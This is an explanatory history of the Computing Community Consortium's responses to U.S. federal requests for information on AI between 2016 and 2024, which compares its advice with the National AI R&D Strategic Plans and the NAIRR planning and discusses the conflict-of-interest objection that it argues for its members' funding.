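# Computing Community Consortium responses to federal requests for information on AI, 2016–2024

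## What the CCC is and how it answers federal requests

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) is a committee of U.S. computing researchers within the Computing Research Association (CRA), whose members are North American computing departments and laboratories. Its funding comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that pays for much of the country's basic research. The CCC mainly holds workshops and produces reports on where computing research should go over the next decade or two, including the AI Roadmap of August 2019. It also answers federal agencies' public requests for advice, which are called requests for information (RFIs) or requests for comment. Between 2016 and 2024, it answered sixteen such requests on artificial intelligence.

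### The committee and its funding

NSF initiated the consortium by inviting proposals for one in March 2006, and CRA submitted a proposal in October. Letters of support came from 132 doctoral programs, 16 companies, seven national laboratories and research centers, and five professional societies, according to the history in the Computing Community Consortium's *About the CCC*. NSF and CRA reached an agreement late that year. The consortium's purpose, according to NSF's *General Programmatic Terms and Conditions for the Computing Community Consortium (CCC)*, was to "provide a voice for the national computing research community."

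CCC has a governing council of 22 researchers, who serve staggered three-year terms, plus a chair and a vice chair. The council meets three times a year and holds monthly calls in between. A CCC subcommittee takes open nominations and selects new members with oversight from both CRA and NSF, according to CCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CRA keeps fiscal and policy oversight, but few people sit on both the council and CRA's board, and CCC describes its autonomy as significant.

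NSF funds CCC through a cooperative agreement, which it uses instead of an ordinary grant when it expects to be substantially involved in the work. The original terms require an NSF official to approve the chair and council members, and CRA to send the agency quarterly reports. CRA still needed that approval when it named the computer scientist Bill Gropp as chair in October 2025, and the appointment had to wait because a government shutdown had closed NSF (Hazenbush, 2025, *Bill Gropp Named Chair of CRA’s Computing Community Consortium (CCC)*). CCC's leaders also speak every month with the heads of NSF's computing directorate. In January 2024, after a new competition, NSF awarded CCC $5 million for two years (Griffin and Hazenbush, 2024, *CCC Receives $5 Million NSF Award to Continue Catalyzing the Research Community*). NSF renewed the funding in August 2026, and Mackoul (2026), in *NSF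 Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning*, expects the renewal to support the work through 2030.

A CCC response is not a statement by NSF. Aiken, Allen and colleagues (2025) state in *CRA's Response to the Request for Information*, which CRA prepared with CCC's help, that the opinions are their own and do not necessarily reflect the views of their employers or NSF. Bradley, Krintz and Moses (2022) include a similar disclaimer about NSF in a CCC workshop report, *Building Resilience to Climate Driven Extreme Events with Computing Innovations*. The original terms do not require CCC to clear a response with NSF before filing it. However, CCC says it consults closely with NSF on everything it does, and NSF co-issued some of the requests that CCC answered.

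The Computing Community Consortium's job includes both contact with government and advocacy. In later terms, NSF made dealing with federal policymakers "at all levels" one of the chair's duties. CCC's *Introduction to the CCC and the CCC Council* (2020), a briefing for council members, puts rapid response to requests first in its account of the mission. In explaining the council's role, CCC points out that physicists, astronomers and life scientists increased their funding by speaking with one voice. Critics could therefore object that CCC argues for its own members' funding.

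### How a request for information works

An RFI begins with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official announcements. A short, typical example is *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published on June 27, 2016. OSTP said it wanted a view of AI "across all sectors" so it could recommend directions for research.

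OSTP then asked about eleven numbered topics, starting with the legal and governance implications of AI and including safety and control, research gaps, student training, useful data sets and the role of incentive prizes. The last topic was anything else OSTP should consider. Respondents could choose which topics to address but had to give the number of each one they answered.

OSTP would not consider responses that were longer than 2,000 words or arrived after July 22, which gave respondents 25 days. Responses were voluntary and unpaid, and could be sent by web form, fax or post. OSTP warned that it might post them online unchanged, and asked respondents to leave out trade secrets and personal details. Under the word limit, anyone who addressed all eleven topics had about 180 words for each, so leaving out a topic is weak evidence that a respondent had no view on it.

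Other agencies have allowed longer responses. The task force that planned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared facility to give researchers computing power, data and tools, considered the first ten pages of each response. It published all 84 responses in a single document, *NAIRR RFI 2021 Responses* (2023), with a note that they did not represent the government's views. A second request drew 23 responses, which the task force released the same way in *NAIRR RFI 2022 Responses* (2023).

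The number of responses to a federal request varies widely. NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* lists 46 entries for a 2018 request on research priorities, including CCC, OpenAI, Microsoft, the American Medical Association and a few private individuals. Five years later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received roughly 1,447 comments on AI accountability, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). Officials could therefore overlook a single submission much more easily in 2023 than in 2018.

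An agency that issues an RFI does not have to adopt the suggestions it receives, reply to them or explain why it did not follow them. In 2016, OSTP did not even commit to publishing the responses. By contrast, when an agency makes a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to consider the relevant comments and publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose.

In some later notices, agencies promised a little more. NITRD (2018) wrote that the public's input "will inform" its revision of the research plan. In 2022 the agencies said they would consider the input when they updated the plan again, according to a notice that the American Economic Association circulated. NTIA went furthest. It said in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) that it would "rely on these comments", along with other public engagement, to draft a report, though this still left it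 free to decide which comments to rely on.

Agencies can also reuse comments submitted for earlier requests. When OSTP asked about national AI priorities in May 2023, it said it would also draw on the responses to five other recent requests. The CCC had already responded to four of them (Hunter, 2023, *The CCC Responds to OSTP's Request for Information*).

### OSTP, NITRD and the Strategic Plan

Most of the relevant requests came from two offices, OSTP and the National Coordination Office of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD). Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president and the president's staff on science and technology, in fields from the economy and national security to health and the environment. NITRD coordinates computing research across federal agencies. Its National Coordination Office often issues requests on behalf of OSTP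 or interagency committees, and the Federal Register lists that office under NSF.

Both work on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan (the Strategic Plan), which sets priorities for federally funded AI research. Agencies use it to guide their own programs, each within its own mission. The government issued the first version in 2016 and revised it in 2019 and 2023. The 2019 version has eight strategies, which Wright (2019), in *White House Releases National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, lists in full:

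1. long-term investment in AI research
2. methods for collaboration between people and AI
3. the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI
4. the safety and security of AI systems
5. shared public data sets and environments for training and testing
6. standards and benchmarks for measuring AI
7. a better understanding of the research workforce that the country needs
8. partnerships between government and the private sector

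CCC's submissions predate the plans they were meant to inform, because the government asks for comment well before it publishes. NITRD opened its request on September 26, 2018, and closed it on October 26. The revised plan came out on June 21, 2019, nearly eight months after the request closed. CCC's 2018 response is therefore both a comment on the 2016 plan and a contribution to the 2019 plan. The second round took longer. OSTP's *Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022) appeared on February 2, 2022, and the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) followed in May 2023. CCC submitted its 2022 response for this later plan.

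NITRD considered the first batch of responses before issuing the 2019 plan, according to *Trends in Responses to the RFI on the Update* (2020), a government memo that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) obtained through a freedom-of-information request. According to the memo, the revision kept most of the 2016 plan and added the eighth strategy, on partnerships. In April 2025 NITRD asked for input again, this time on how to rewrite the 2023 plan, and CRA replied with CCC's assistance, as the Computing Community Consortium's *CRA and CCC Respond to OSTP RFI* (2025) reported.

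### How CCC drafts a response

CCC's blog publicizes many federal requests so that researchers can reply independently. For CCC's own reply, the committee recruits members of the research community, who gather the main points and combine a range of opinions into one text, according to *CCC’s Recent Responses to the Community Highlights* (Hunter, 2023). Hunter, a member of CCC's staff, counted five such responses in a couple of months that summer. Contributors usually sign with their names and institutions, as do the staff members who helped.

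A small group writes each response, and its make-up depends on the subject. Thirteen people, including a researcher at Parkview Health and a CCC staff member, wrote the 2023 response on AI accountability (Hunter 2023, *CCC Responds to NTIA Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*). Six months later, eight council and staff members answered the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, on the government's own use of AI. Griffin (2023) lists their names in *CCC Responds to OMB RFC on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*.

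CCC sometimes responds jointly with other organizations. *CCC CRA AAAI Response to NAIRR Implementation Plan* (Bradley, Bliss et al., 2021) is a joint response from CCC, the industry committee of the Computing Research Association (CRA), and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. In 2018 CCC filed alone, and several societies then endorsed its response in a separate statement (CRA, *CCC Response to NITRD RFI on Update to the National Artificial Intelligence*, 2018).

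CCC has described its responses as written "on behalf of the community", a phrase that appears twice in the 2019 entries of its *Posts Tagged ‘RFI’*. However, the procedure it describes is closer to an expert panel than to a poll of the field. Two CRA responses on a new NSF directorate went out for wider comment in August 2023, after they had been submitted.

CCC's responses also share many of the same authors. David Danks, David Jensen and Daniel Lopresti signed both the response on AI accountability and the one on government use of AI. Three other people who signed the accountability response had signed the NAIRR response of 2021. Danks assisted with 26 responses during his time on the council from 2021 to 2025, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Posts Tagged ‘CCC Council’*. This overlap may partly explain any consistency in CCC's positions from year to year.

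### The submissions on AI, 2016 to 2024

The Computing Community Consortium's *CCC Responds to the Community*, a running list of its responses, also covers cybersecurity, semiconductors, health data and other subjects. The sixteen responses below concern AI directly or, in the case of biometrics, contributed to OSTP's work on national AI priorities. Half answer requests that agencies published between April 2023 and March 2024, when generative AI and the October 30, 2023, executive order on AI prompted much of the government to seek information. The five core submissions cover AI as a field, the two revisions of the Strategic Plan, accountability, and national priorities.

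| Request published | Agency | Subject | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | OSTP | Future of AI | Yes |
| September 2018 | NITRD | Strategic Plan, for the 2019 revision | Yes |
| July 2021 | OSTP and NSF | Implementation plan for NAIRR | |
| August 2021 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Framework for managing AI risks | |
| October 2021 | OSTP | Uses of biometric technologies | |
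| February 2022 | OSTP | Strategic Plan, for the 2023 revision | Yes |
| May 2022 | OSTP and NSF | Interim findings on NAIRR | |
| August 2022 | NIST | Second draft of the AI risk framework | |
| April 2023 | NTIA | AI accountability | Yes |
| May 2023 | OSTP | National AI priorities | Yes |
| May 2023 | President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Generative AI | |
| May 2023 | Food and Drug Administration | AI in drug development | |
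| November 2023 | Office of Management and Budget | Federal agencies' own use of AI | |
| December 2023 | NIST | NIST's tasks under the executive order | |
| February 2024 | NTIA | Open model weights (published parameters that let others run and modify a model) | |
| March 2024 | Department of Energy | The department's tasks under the executive order | |

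## 2016 to 2019: the future of AI and the first revision of the research plan

CCC's first two core submissions drew on work already under way. In 2016 it sent OSTP a summary of a workshop on AI and social problems. In 2018 it told NITRD what it thought AI research still lacked and offered officials the AI Roadmap, a larger document it had only begun to prepare.

### The 2016 submission

On June 7, 2016, CCC, OSTP and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a workshop called Artificial Intelligence for Social Good. Its themes were urban computing, environmental sustainability, health and public welfare, according to Wright (2016) in *The Future of AI*. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave a keynote on how AI can support people and society, and Lynn Overmann of OSTP gave the other, on criminal justice.

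OSTP published its request for information 20 days later. CCC replied with a summary of the workshop, so the discussions it reported took place before OSTP had published its questions. It organized the text by the four themes and added six points common to all of them. It did not number the questions it was answering, although the notice told respondents to do so. OSTP published the submission anyway, as number 137 in its compendium of responses. The contents bear on OSTP's eleven topics very unevenly:

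| OSTP's topic | What CCC offered |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal and governance implications | Legal obstacles to getting data and testing systems on real populations; no proposed laws |
| 2. AI for public good | Nearly the whole submission |
| 3. Safety and control | Methods that cope with uncertainty; nothing on keeping AI systems under control |
| 4. Social and economic implications | Benefits for mobility, health and welfare; nothing on job losses |
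| 5. Fundamental questions common to most sciences | No separate answer |
| 6. Research gaps | Biased and missing data, causal reasoning, explanation, models of social behavior |
| 7. Scientific and technical training | Long-term programs for scientists who apply AI to social problems; nothing on keeping faculty |
| 8. Multidisciplinary research | Funding that brings AI researchers and local governments together |
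| 9. Training data sets | Better data and shared platforms; no particular data set to release |
| 10. Incentive prizes | Nothing |
| 11. Anything else | No separate answer |

CCC's comments on cities were mainly about transportation. Poor transportation keeps people from preventive healthcare and from supermarkets with healthy food, and commuting takes time from study and family. Cities can now collect detailed records of how people travel. CCC described three stages in using these records: describing travel patterns, predicting them with machine learning (software that learns patterns from data), and using optimization and game theory to help decide what to do. Pilot projects had already reached the third stage. Some adjusted traffic lights in real time, and others sent small vehicles to carry passengers between their homes and transit lines. CCC wanted more and larger pilots, covering pedestrians,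 bicycles, cars, vans and buses together. It cautioned that people change their habits when new transportation appears, which affects how well the system works.

The environmental section starts with data collection, where AI helps researchers decide where to put camera traps, drones and sensor networks. Researchers then build models of how species migrate, reproduce and die, and combine them with the costs and benefits of different policies. CCC's examples included deciding which land to buy so that the red-cockaded woodpecker can spread, and which California rice fields to rent for migrating birds. A project called PAWS used game theory to plan game wardens' patrols for the greatest deterrent effect at the lowest cost. CCC acknowledged that the models in such work generally assumed that climate, land use and animal behavior would stay the same. It asked for more research on methods that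 allow for risk, including unforeseen risks.

In healthcare, CCC could point to several systems already in use. One, nEmesis, analyzed social media to help health departments find restaurants that were making people ill. In 2014, a program funded by the Defense Department gave military doctors a tool to guide treatment of invasive fungal infections. It was also testing a tool for massive blood transfusions in a two-year trial at a civilian hospital. A third kind monitored electronic health records and flagged patients at risk of septic shock much earlier than standard care did.

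CCC wanted to go further and model people's overall health, so that fewer of them would need a hospital. This would mean combining medical records with genetic, environmental and social media data, and with data from social services and law enforcement. The obstacles CCC listed were privacy, biased data and weak incentives for sharing data.

CCC was least satisfied with AI's progress in public welfare, where it wrote that AI had "not had a lot of impact", though it gave three examples. The University of Chicago and the city's health department had built a system to predict which children were at risk of lead poisoning, so that inspectors could act before the children were poisoned. School districts were working with universities to identify students who were unlikely to finish high school on time. The University of Chicago was also trying to identify police officers at risk of "adverse incidents"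 so that supervisors could intervene.

CCC said progress had been slow partly because few AI researchers knew the particular problems of public welfare and officials had little experience working with researchers. It recommended funding to bring the two groups together around local needs, and projects long enough to avoid quick, "feel-good" results.

Several of these systems make predictions about vulnerable people, and CCC proposed more of them, including better detection of adults at risk of homelessness or jail. It acknowledged the danger of biased data and called for an ethical framework to weigh costs and benefits. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organizations, was more specific in its own response, arguing that independent review might be necessary to ensure that automated decisions are fair. CCC asked for "mechanisms to ensure fairness"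 but did not say who should operate them.

The submission ends with the six common points. CCC's reasoning was that people had mostly applied AI as narrow technology to narrow problems, and that the same needs kept appearing when anyone tried to do more. It recommended:

1. better and more widely available data
2. technology and policies that protect privacy and secure data
3. ways to encourage collaboration during development and adoption afterward
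4. mechanisms for fair, transparent, accountable and reliable decisions
5. accurate measurement of what a technology does over different lengths of time
6. long-term programs to train scientists in AI for complex social and technical systems

These recommendations are broad and include no funding amounts. Other respondents in OSTP's compendium were more specific. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the long-term effects of AI, asked that at least 5% of AI funding go to safety, robustness and related work. Officers of the special interest group on AI at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, answered OSTP's questions in order and suggested fellowships for promising AI faculty.

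The Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another nonprofit, also wrote at length about how to keep very capable AI systems working toward the goals people intend. CCC did not discuss this, but that may not reflect its views. It was summarizing its own workshop, and OSTP had held a separate one on safety and control with Carnegie Mellon University.

### The government's 2016 report and plan

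The White House (2016) released all 161 responses on September 6. On October 12 it published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed the state of AI, its uses and the public policy questions it raised, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report also described AI's potential to solve some of society's greatest challenges, which was the premise of CCC's workshop.

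That agreement is weak evidence that the submission had any effect. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) developed the report, and NSTC lists the request for information and five workshops that OSTP hosted with universities and other groups as the public outreach behind it. OSTP had helped run CCC's workshop and supplied one of its keynote speakers, so officials could have picked up the same ideas there without reading the submission.

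The first Strategic Plan, also from 2016, dealt with research funding more directly. The Computing Community Consortium described it as concentrating on areas that industry seemed unlikely to address. Its seven strategies are the first seven of the eight in the 2019 version. Four of them overlap with CCC's submission: long-term investment, the ethical and social implications of AI, shared data sets, and the research workforce.

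Two other apparent matches are looser. The plan's strategy on collaboration concerned people working with AI systems, while CCC had mainly meant researchers working with governments and communities. The plan also called for standards and benchmarks to measure AI, whereas CCC wanted to measure what happens to people after a technology is introduced.

Even the closer matches do not show that CCC had influence, since other groups made the same points. The ACM group had also asked for long-term basic research and for data sets that researchers could use freely. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wanted the government to fund basic research and release accurate data. Public welfare, where CCC had seen the most unmet need, did not get its own strategy.

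### The 2018 submission

Two years later, NITRD asked whether and how to revise the plan. It invited comments on existing aims and suggestions for adding, changing or removing them, according to a Computing Community Consortium blog post (2018). CCC's director, Ann Drobnis, submitted its response. The positions described here come from the summary in CRA's *CCC Response to NITRD RFI* (2018), not from the full text.

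CCC began by agreeing with the government that AI would transform society and that progress would depend on sustained support for fundamental research. It then set out what it saw as the long-term aim of the field: systems that understand their environment and interact with it intelligently. Learning would probably contribute to many of these systems, CCC argued, but would be "only part of a truly intelligent system". It drew attention to three other attributes:

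- An intelligent system will probably have many components that do different jobs.
- It will work in a setting that often includes people and other AI systems.
- Further progress, especially with large amounts of data, will require computer systems with faster and cheaper processing, communications and storage.

In practice, this was a case for spreading research money beyond machine learning, which was then getting most of the attention. Others held similar views. At a conference that fall, NSF head France Córdova said that machine learning was often mentioned but was "only one small piece" of AI, according to the Computing Community Consortium (CCC). The argument also suited CCC's constituency, which includes researchers who design processors, networks and storage as well as AI researchers.

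The claim about learning has only partly held up. A large language model, which learns mainly by predicting text, can now translate, write software and work through mathematical problems. In 2018, developers usually built separate systems for these tasks. Learning therefore does much more than CCC's wording implied. CCC's point about components still applies to many complete products, in which developers connect a model to search engines, stored records and programs that run or check its output. CCC's point about hardware has held up best, because the large models depended on huge increases in computing power.

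CCC also hoped that officials would treat its "intermediary recommendations" and the unfinished AI Roadmap as input to the revised plan. It argued that the issues were too complex to handle without a concerted effort to set research priorities and plan long-term investments, and it was organizing such an effort itself.

CCC had announced the roadmap on September 20, 2018, six days before NITRD opened its request, so it did not start the project to answer NITRD. But it presented the project as support for the administration's work on AI, and planned workshops for academic and industrial researchers and federal officials. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Bart Selman of Cornell University led the project.

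### The endorsement and AAAI's separate response

AAAI, ACM's U.S. Technology Policy Committee, CRA, and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) endorsed CCC's comments in a one-page letter, the *Joint Society Response* (2018). They said they together represented more than 200 institutions and 100,000 computing professionals. They wrote that AI was far from a "solved problem" and, citing CCC's comments, that researchers still lacked the science needed to make AI systems reliable, replicable and scalable.

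The societies wrote in the letter that they expected a roadmap to matter because a similar one had worked for robotics. Researchers had produced it about ten years earlier, and the societies credited it with leading to the National Robotics Initiative, a multiyear federal program involving several agencies. CCC's AI Roadmap followed that model. In its 2016 response to OSTP, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had complained that the robotics program supported only robots that work alongside people, and so ruled out research on robots that could replace workers.

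The endorsement shows broad agreement among computing societies, but it was not an independent review. CRA is CCC's parent organization, and the letter's contact person worked there. AAAI had chosen Gil, one of the roadmap's two leaders, as its next president. According to NITRD's list, the other three endorsers also submitted their own responses, with Gil as the respondent for AAAI.

The AAAI (2018) response was much more detailed than CCC's summary and went through all seven strategies of the 2016 plan. AAAI's president and past president prepared it with the association's government relations committee. Like CCC, AAAI thought that current learning methods were not enough. It wrote that neither supervised learning from text, which uses examples that people have labeled with the right answer, nor databases written by hand had given AI systems the common sense that all people have. Language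 models have since acquired a great deal of this knowledge from text, although mostly by predicting unlabeled text.

Like CCC, AAAI expected AI systems to work closely with people, so it saw value in systems explaining their reasoning, which few could do. AAAI argued that explanations would help people decide how far to trust a system, help developers find errors, and let investigators examine a decision afterward.

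AAAI discussed safety, which the summary of CCC's response does not mention. It wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering that would learn from other branches of engineering. It said autonomous systems are hard to control because they can make decisions faster, and in more places, than people can monitor. It suggested that the government consider limiting their speed and scale in some settings, and cited high-speed financial trading as a warning. But it also reported that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligent AI, and it opposed curtailing research over what it called false perceptions of threat.

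AAAI also recommended that laws develop step by step, based on a system's autonomy and purpose, instead of covering all AI at once. It wanted agencies to form joint working groups to write research roadmaps and funding programs. It also asked the government to find a new way to certify AI systems that adapt, because a system could take a decade or more to get through existing purchasing rules, particularly at the Defense Department. For universities, which were losing faculty to companies and foreign students to other countries, AAAI wanted many more graduate fellowships and steadier funding.

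AAAI's response explained why steady funding mattered. NSF's earlier interdisciplinary programs had been effective, but their momentum lasted only a few years. A professor who expects the money to run out has little reason to risk building a research program across several fields. CCC called for long-term investment out of the same concern, but AAAI gave officials a reason and a remedy they could act on.

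### The AI Roadmap and the 2019 plan

CCC had promised the roadmap for spring 2019, and an executive summary, Gil and Selman (2019), *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, is dated March 2019. EPIC obtained a copy of that summary through its information request to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. At least one part of the government therefore received a version of the roadmap, but the people revising the Strategic Plan may not have read it.

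CCC published a full draft on May 13 and took public comments until May 28. Wright (2019) reports in *Request Comments on Draft* that more than a hundred AI professionals had already taken part. By then Gil was AAAI's president and Selman its president-elect. Their draft lists a steering committee that included CCC's chair, vice chair and director, and a researcher from Amazon.

The government issued the revised plan on June 21, 2019, and CCC published the final roadmap in August, too late to shape it. Officials could have used the March summary or the May draft, but the draft appeared less than six weeks before the plan.

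The final roadmap has three research themes. Integrated intelligence involves combining separate AI abilities into one system and giving it broad knowledge of the world. Meaningful interaction covers collaboration and communication between people and AI. Self-aware learning concerns systems that learn from less data and can estimate how reliable their learning is. The first two themes develop points from CCC's 2018 response about systems with many components and AI that works among people. The third gives learning more prominence than that response did, but still treats the methods of the time as inadequate.

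It is hard to credit CCC with any particular change in the 2019 plan. According to the government memo that EPIC obtained, the revision largely kept the 2016 plan, apart from adding a strategy on partnerships. CCC had wanted continued support for fundamental research, and the revision kept long-term investment as its first strategy, but the 2016 plan already included that strategy and the one on collaboration between people and AI.

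The new strategy, on partnerships, is also hard to trace to CCC. CCC was bringing academic and industrial researchers together for the roadmap, but the summary of its response doesn't include a request for a strategy on partnerships. The response's more distinctive points, about systems with many components and the need for better hardware, did not become separate strategies. CCC, AAAI and other respondents who supported federal research may have strengthened the case for keeping what was already in the plan.

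## 2021 to 2023: research infrastructure, the second revision and national priorities

By 2021 Congress had ordered a plan for NAIRR, a shared facility for AI researchers similar to an idea in the AI Roadmap. OSTP and NSF set up a task force that June and asked the public for advice in July. CCC, AAAI and CRA's industry committee replied jointly in September.

### The joint response on NAIRR

In *Response to Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan*, Bradley, Bliss and colleagues (2021) argued that NAIRR should be much more than a bank of computers. The eight authors included CCC's chair, AAAI's president and a researcher at the software company VMware. They wrote that fixed data sets "can only provide a starting point", and they wanted AI systems to work in real settings, choose which data to collect next and learn from the results. One example was an "AI-ready research hospital",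 where AI researchers around the country would work remotely with clinicians on systems that monitor patients and advise on treatment. They also suggested a materials laboratory with automated experiments and a facility for developing robots that help people live at home.

The case for fixed data turned out to be stronger than the response acknowledged. Companies made a lot of progress with large language models built mainly from fixed collections of text. But developers now also train models by having them act, use tools and learn from the outcome, which is closer to what the response described.

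The response relied heavily on the AI Roadmap. It first argued that each of the roadmap's three research themes needed this kind of interactive setting. It then described "open AI platforms and resources" in almost the same words as the roadmap, as a linked collection of data sets, software, stores of knowledge and places to test robots and digital assistants. It modeled the computing infrastructure on the roadmap's proposed National AI Research Centers. According to the Computing Community Consortium, each center would have funding for a decade and support about 100 faculty, 200 AI engineers and 500 students. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* presents these centers and platforms as additions to existing AI programs. The response therefore used a request about one facility to promote much of a larger plan, but it didn't estimate the plan's cost.

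They wanted computers at many sites, close to the data, which would be spread among universities, national laboratories and commercial clouds. They expected few jobs to need all the machines at once, and said researchers with such jobs could apply to use the Department of Energy's largest supercomputers.

They recommended running the network like XSEDE, an NSF program that managed researchers' access to supercomputers at different centers. XSEDE had helped allocate computing time for COVID-19 research in 2020. But it didn't pay for the machines themselves, and the authors wanted NAIRR to have a regular budget for hardware and software.

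They were less clear about how much the government should build. They wrote that government-funded alternatives could not match the capabilities of commercial clouds, and warned against wasteful investment. But they worried about dependence on a single cloud company. They proposed having the large providers subsidize research use, and funding work that makes it easier to use several clouds together.

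Bradley and colleagues covered security in the most detail. They wrote that different data sets would need different restrictions, and that any results derived from a data set should carry the same restrictions as the data. They suggested techniques for using confidential data without exposing it, such as computing on encrypted data. They wanted a security check, similar to an app store's review, before researchers shared software through NAIRR. They also proposed a closed environment in which researchers could attack AI systems to find their weaknesses.

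On ethics, they argued that privacy needs attention at every stage, from collecting data to using the finished system. They wanted AI systems to follow human values, explain their reasoning and make their uncertainty clear. They also asked for incentives for new fields such as AI safety engineering, which AAAI had proposed in 2018, and for work on AI's effects on employment. They proposed these as research aims and did not propose rules for companies that sell AI.

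The effect of this advice is difficult to isolate. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force (2022) cited seven public meetings, discussions with 39 experts and responses from the public. CCC also reached the task force through council member Ian Foster, who spoke at its third meeting about a proposal for a national research cloud (Wright, *Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force Meeting*).

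Some of the task force's recommendations resembled CCC's. FedScoop reported that the task force wanted users to complete regular ethics training and some resources to go to research on trustworthy AI. Its co-chair, Manish Parashar of NSF, couldn't name a nongovernmental body then running computing infrastructure the way the task force proposed. He pointed to NSF's large scientific facilities as a management precedent, whereas CCC and its partners had recommended XSEDE.

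CCC lists a second NAIRR response, from June 2022, on the interim report, but describes only what the agencies asked, not its own response. The response does not appear in the table of contents of OSTP and NSF's official collection, *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022). NSF started a NAIRR pilot in January 2024.

### The 2022 submission and the 2023 Strategic Plan

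OSTP's February 2022 request on the Strategic Plan closed on March 4, according to NITRD's *Request for Information* (2022). CCC replied, but its list of responses again gives only the subject of the request, not which aims CCC wanted to add, change or keep.

A comparison with the plan of May 2023 therefore has to use what CCC had said earlier. On that basis they agreed on a good deal:

| CCC's earlier position | Related part of the 2023 plan |
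|---|---|
| Faster and cheaper computer systems for AI (2018) | Research on hardware for AI, and on AI for designing hardware |
| AI that works among people (2018 and 2021) | A strategy on human-AI collaboration, including the study of mixed teams |
| Shared data, software and test environments (2021) | Shared data sets, large-scale computing, open-source software and more places to test AI |
| Privacy and ethics at every stage (2021) | Research on designing systems to protect privacy and other values |
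| AI teaching at all levels and support for teaching staff (2021) | Teaching materials for all levels and support for higher education staff |

Most of these subjects were already federal priorities. The National Science and Technology Council judged the eight 2019 strategies still broadly valid, kept them all and reused text from both earlier plans. Its writing team of 27 people from federal agencies drew on the public responses and the agencies' own evaluation of the 2019 plan, so a match with CCC's views could have come from either.

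The main addition was a ninth strategy, on international collaboration in AI research. It covers trustworthy AI, shared standards, exchanges of ideas and expertise, and work on global problems such as environmental sustainability and healthcare. CCC probably wasn't the source of this strategy, since neither its 2021 response nor the summary of its 2018 response contains a request for an international program. Officials had also invited comments on international cooperation in the 2022 request, according to the American Economic Association.

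The 2023 plan also added research to measure and manage the risks of generative AI. The technology became a major public concern after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the comment period ended, so the comments could not have prompted this addition.

CCC might still have had some influence on the plan through personal contacts. Erwin Gianchandani, who co-chaired the government's subcommittee on machine learning and AI when the plan came out, had been CCC's first director before he joined NSF. This shows officials knew CCC and its views, but not that they changed the plan because of them.

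### The 2023 submission on national priorities

In the same month as the plan, the White House announced that it was preparing a National AI Strategy to "harness the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI", according to OSTP's *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Unlike the Strategic Plan, the strategy was to cover government action on AI in general, not only research. Comments were due on July 7.

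In its response, CCC argued that academic research leaves room for long-term, curiosity-driven basic research, and that AI cannot advance without it. It also stressed the importance of higher education in developing AI and other technologies. This account relies on Hunter's summary, not the full text, and the summary has no recommendations on safety, civil rights or jobs.

CCC addressed some of these subjects in other responses. The joint NAIRR response had covered safety research and the future of work, and CCC had answered the Commerce Department on AI accountability just weeks before. In August it summarized its response to another White House request, on generative AI. CCC argued that reducing the risks would take policies and regulations as well as new technology and education, with major contributions from the social sciences. It again emphasized the role of academic research.

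The Biden administration apparently never published the National AI Strategy before it left office in January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI on his first day in office and soon asked for a new AI Action Plan. CCC's advice on national priorities therefore never contributed to a published strategy, though officials could have used it in preparing Biden's order.

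### The objection that CCC is arguing for its own funding

In these submissions CCC advised the government to fund academic research, and much of the money would go to CRA's own member departments. Some of the advice also involved work done by the authors' employers. William Gropp, who co-wrote the NAIRR response, directed the University of Illinois center that led XSEDE, which the response recommended as a model. Another co-author worked for VMware, which sold software for running programs across several clouds, and the response recommended public support for work of that kind.

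This makes the agreement among CCC's responses over the years weak evidence for their advice, and it means officials needed other grounds for deciding how much to spend. The advice may still be right, since someone who runs a supercomputing center knows more than most people about how to share supercomputers.

Companies have good reason to neglect some useful research, because they may earn little from a discovery that takes decades to pay off or that competitors can use freely. CRA made this case most fully in March 2025, with CCC's help. Aiken and colleagues argued that industry tends toward incremental or product-driven work, while universities can try many approaches because they don't need to make a profit. They pointed out that university research on computing had often come years before the products that used it. Their examples from AI were the work on neural networks for which John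 Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

People outside universities have made similar arguments. Lynn Parker, who headed the White House's AI office, called for steady federal investment in areas "in which industry has few incentives to invest" (Benesch, Geurkink and colleagues, 2022). The Business Roundtable, whose members are chief executives of large U.S. companies, described federally funded research as vital to private-sector innovation. Its members gain from free results and trained graduates, so they are not neutral either. Still, companies would have less reason to support universities if universities were simply taking money for work that companies would do anyway.

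The historical examples are successes that CRA chose, so they don't show how often publicly funded research failed. Industry has also produced fundamental advances. In 2017, for example, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models. CRA described the two kinds of research as complementary.

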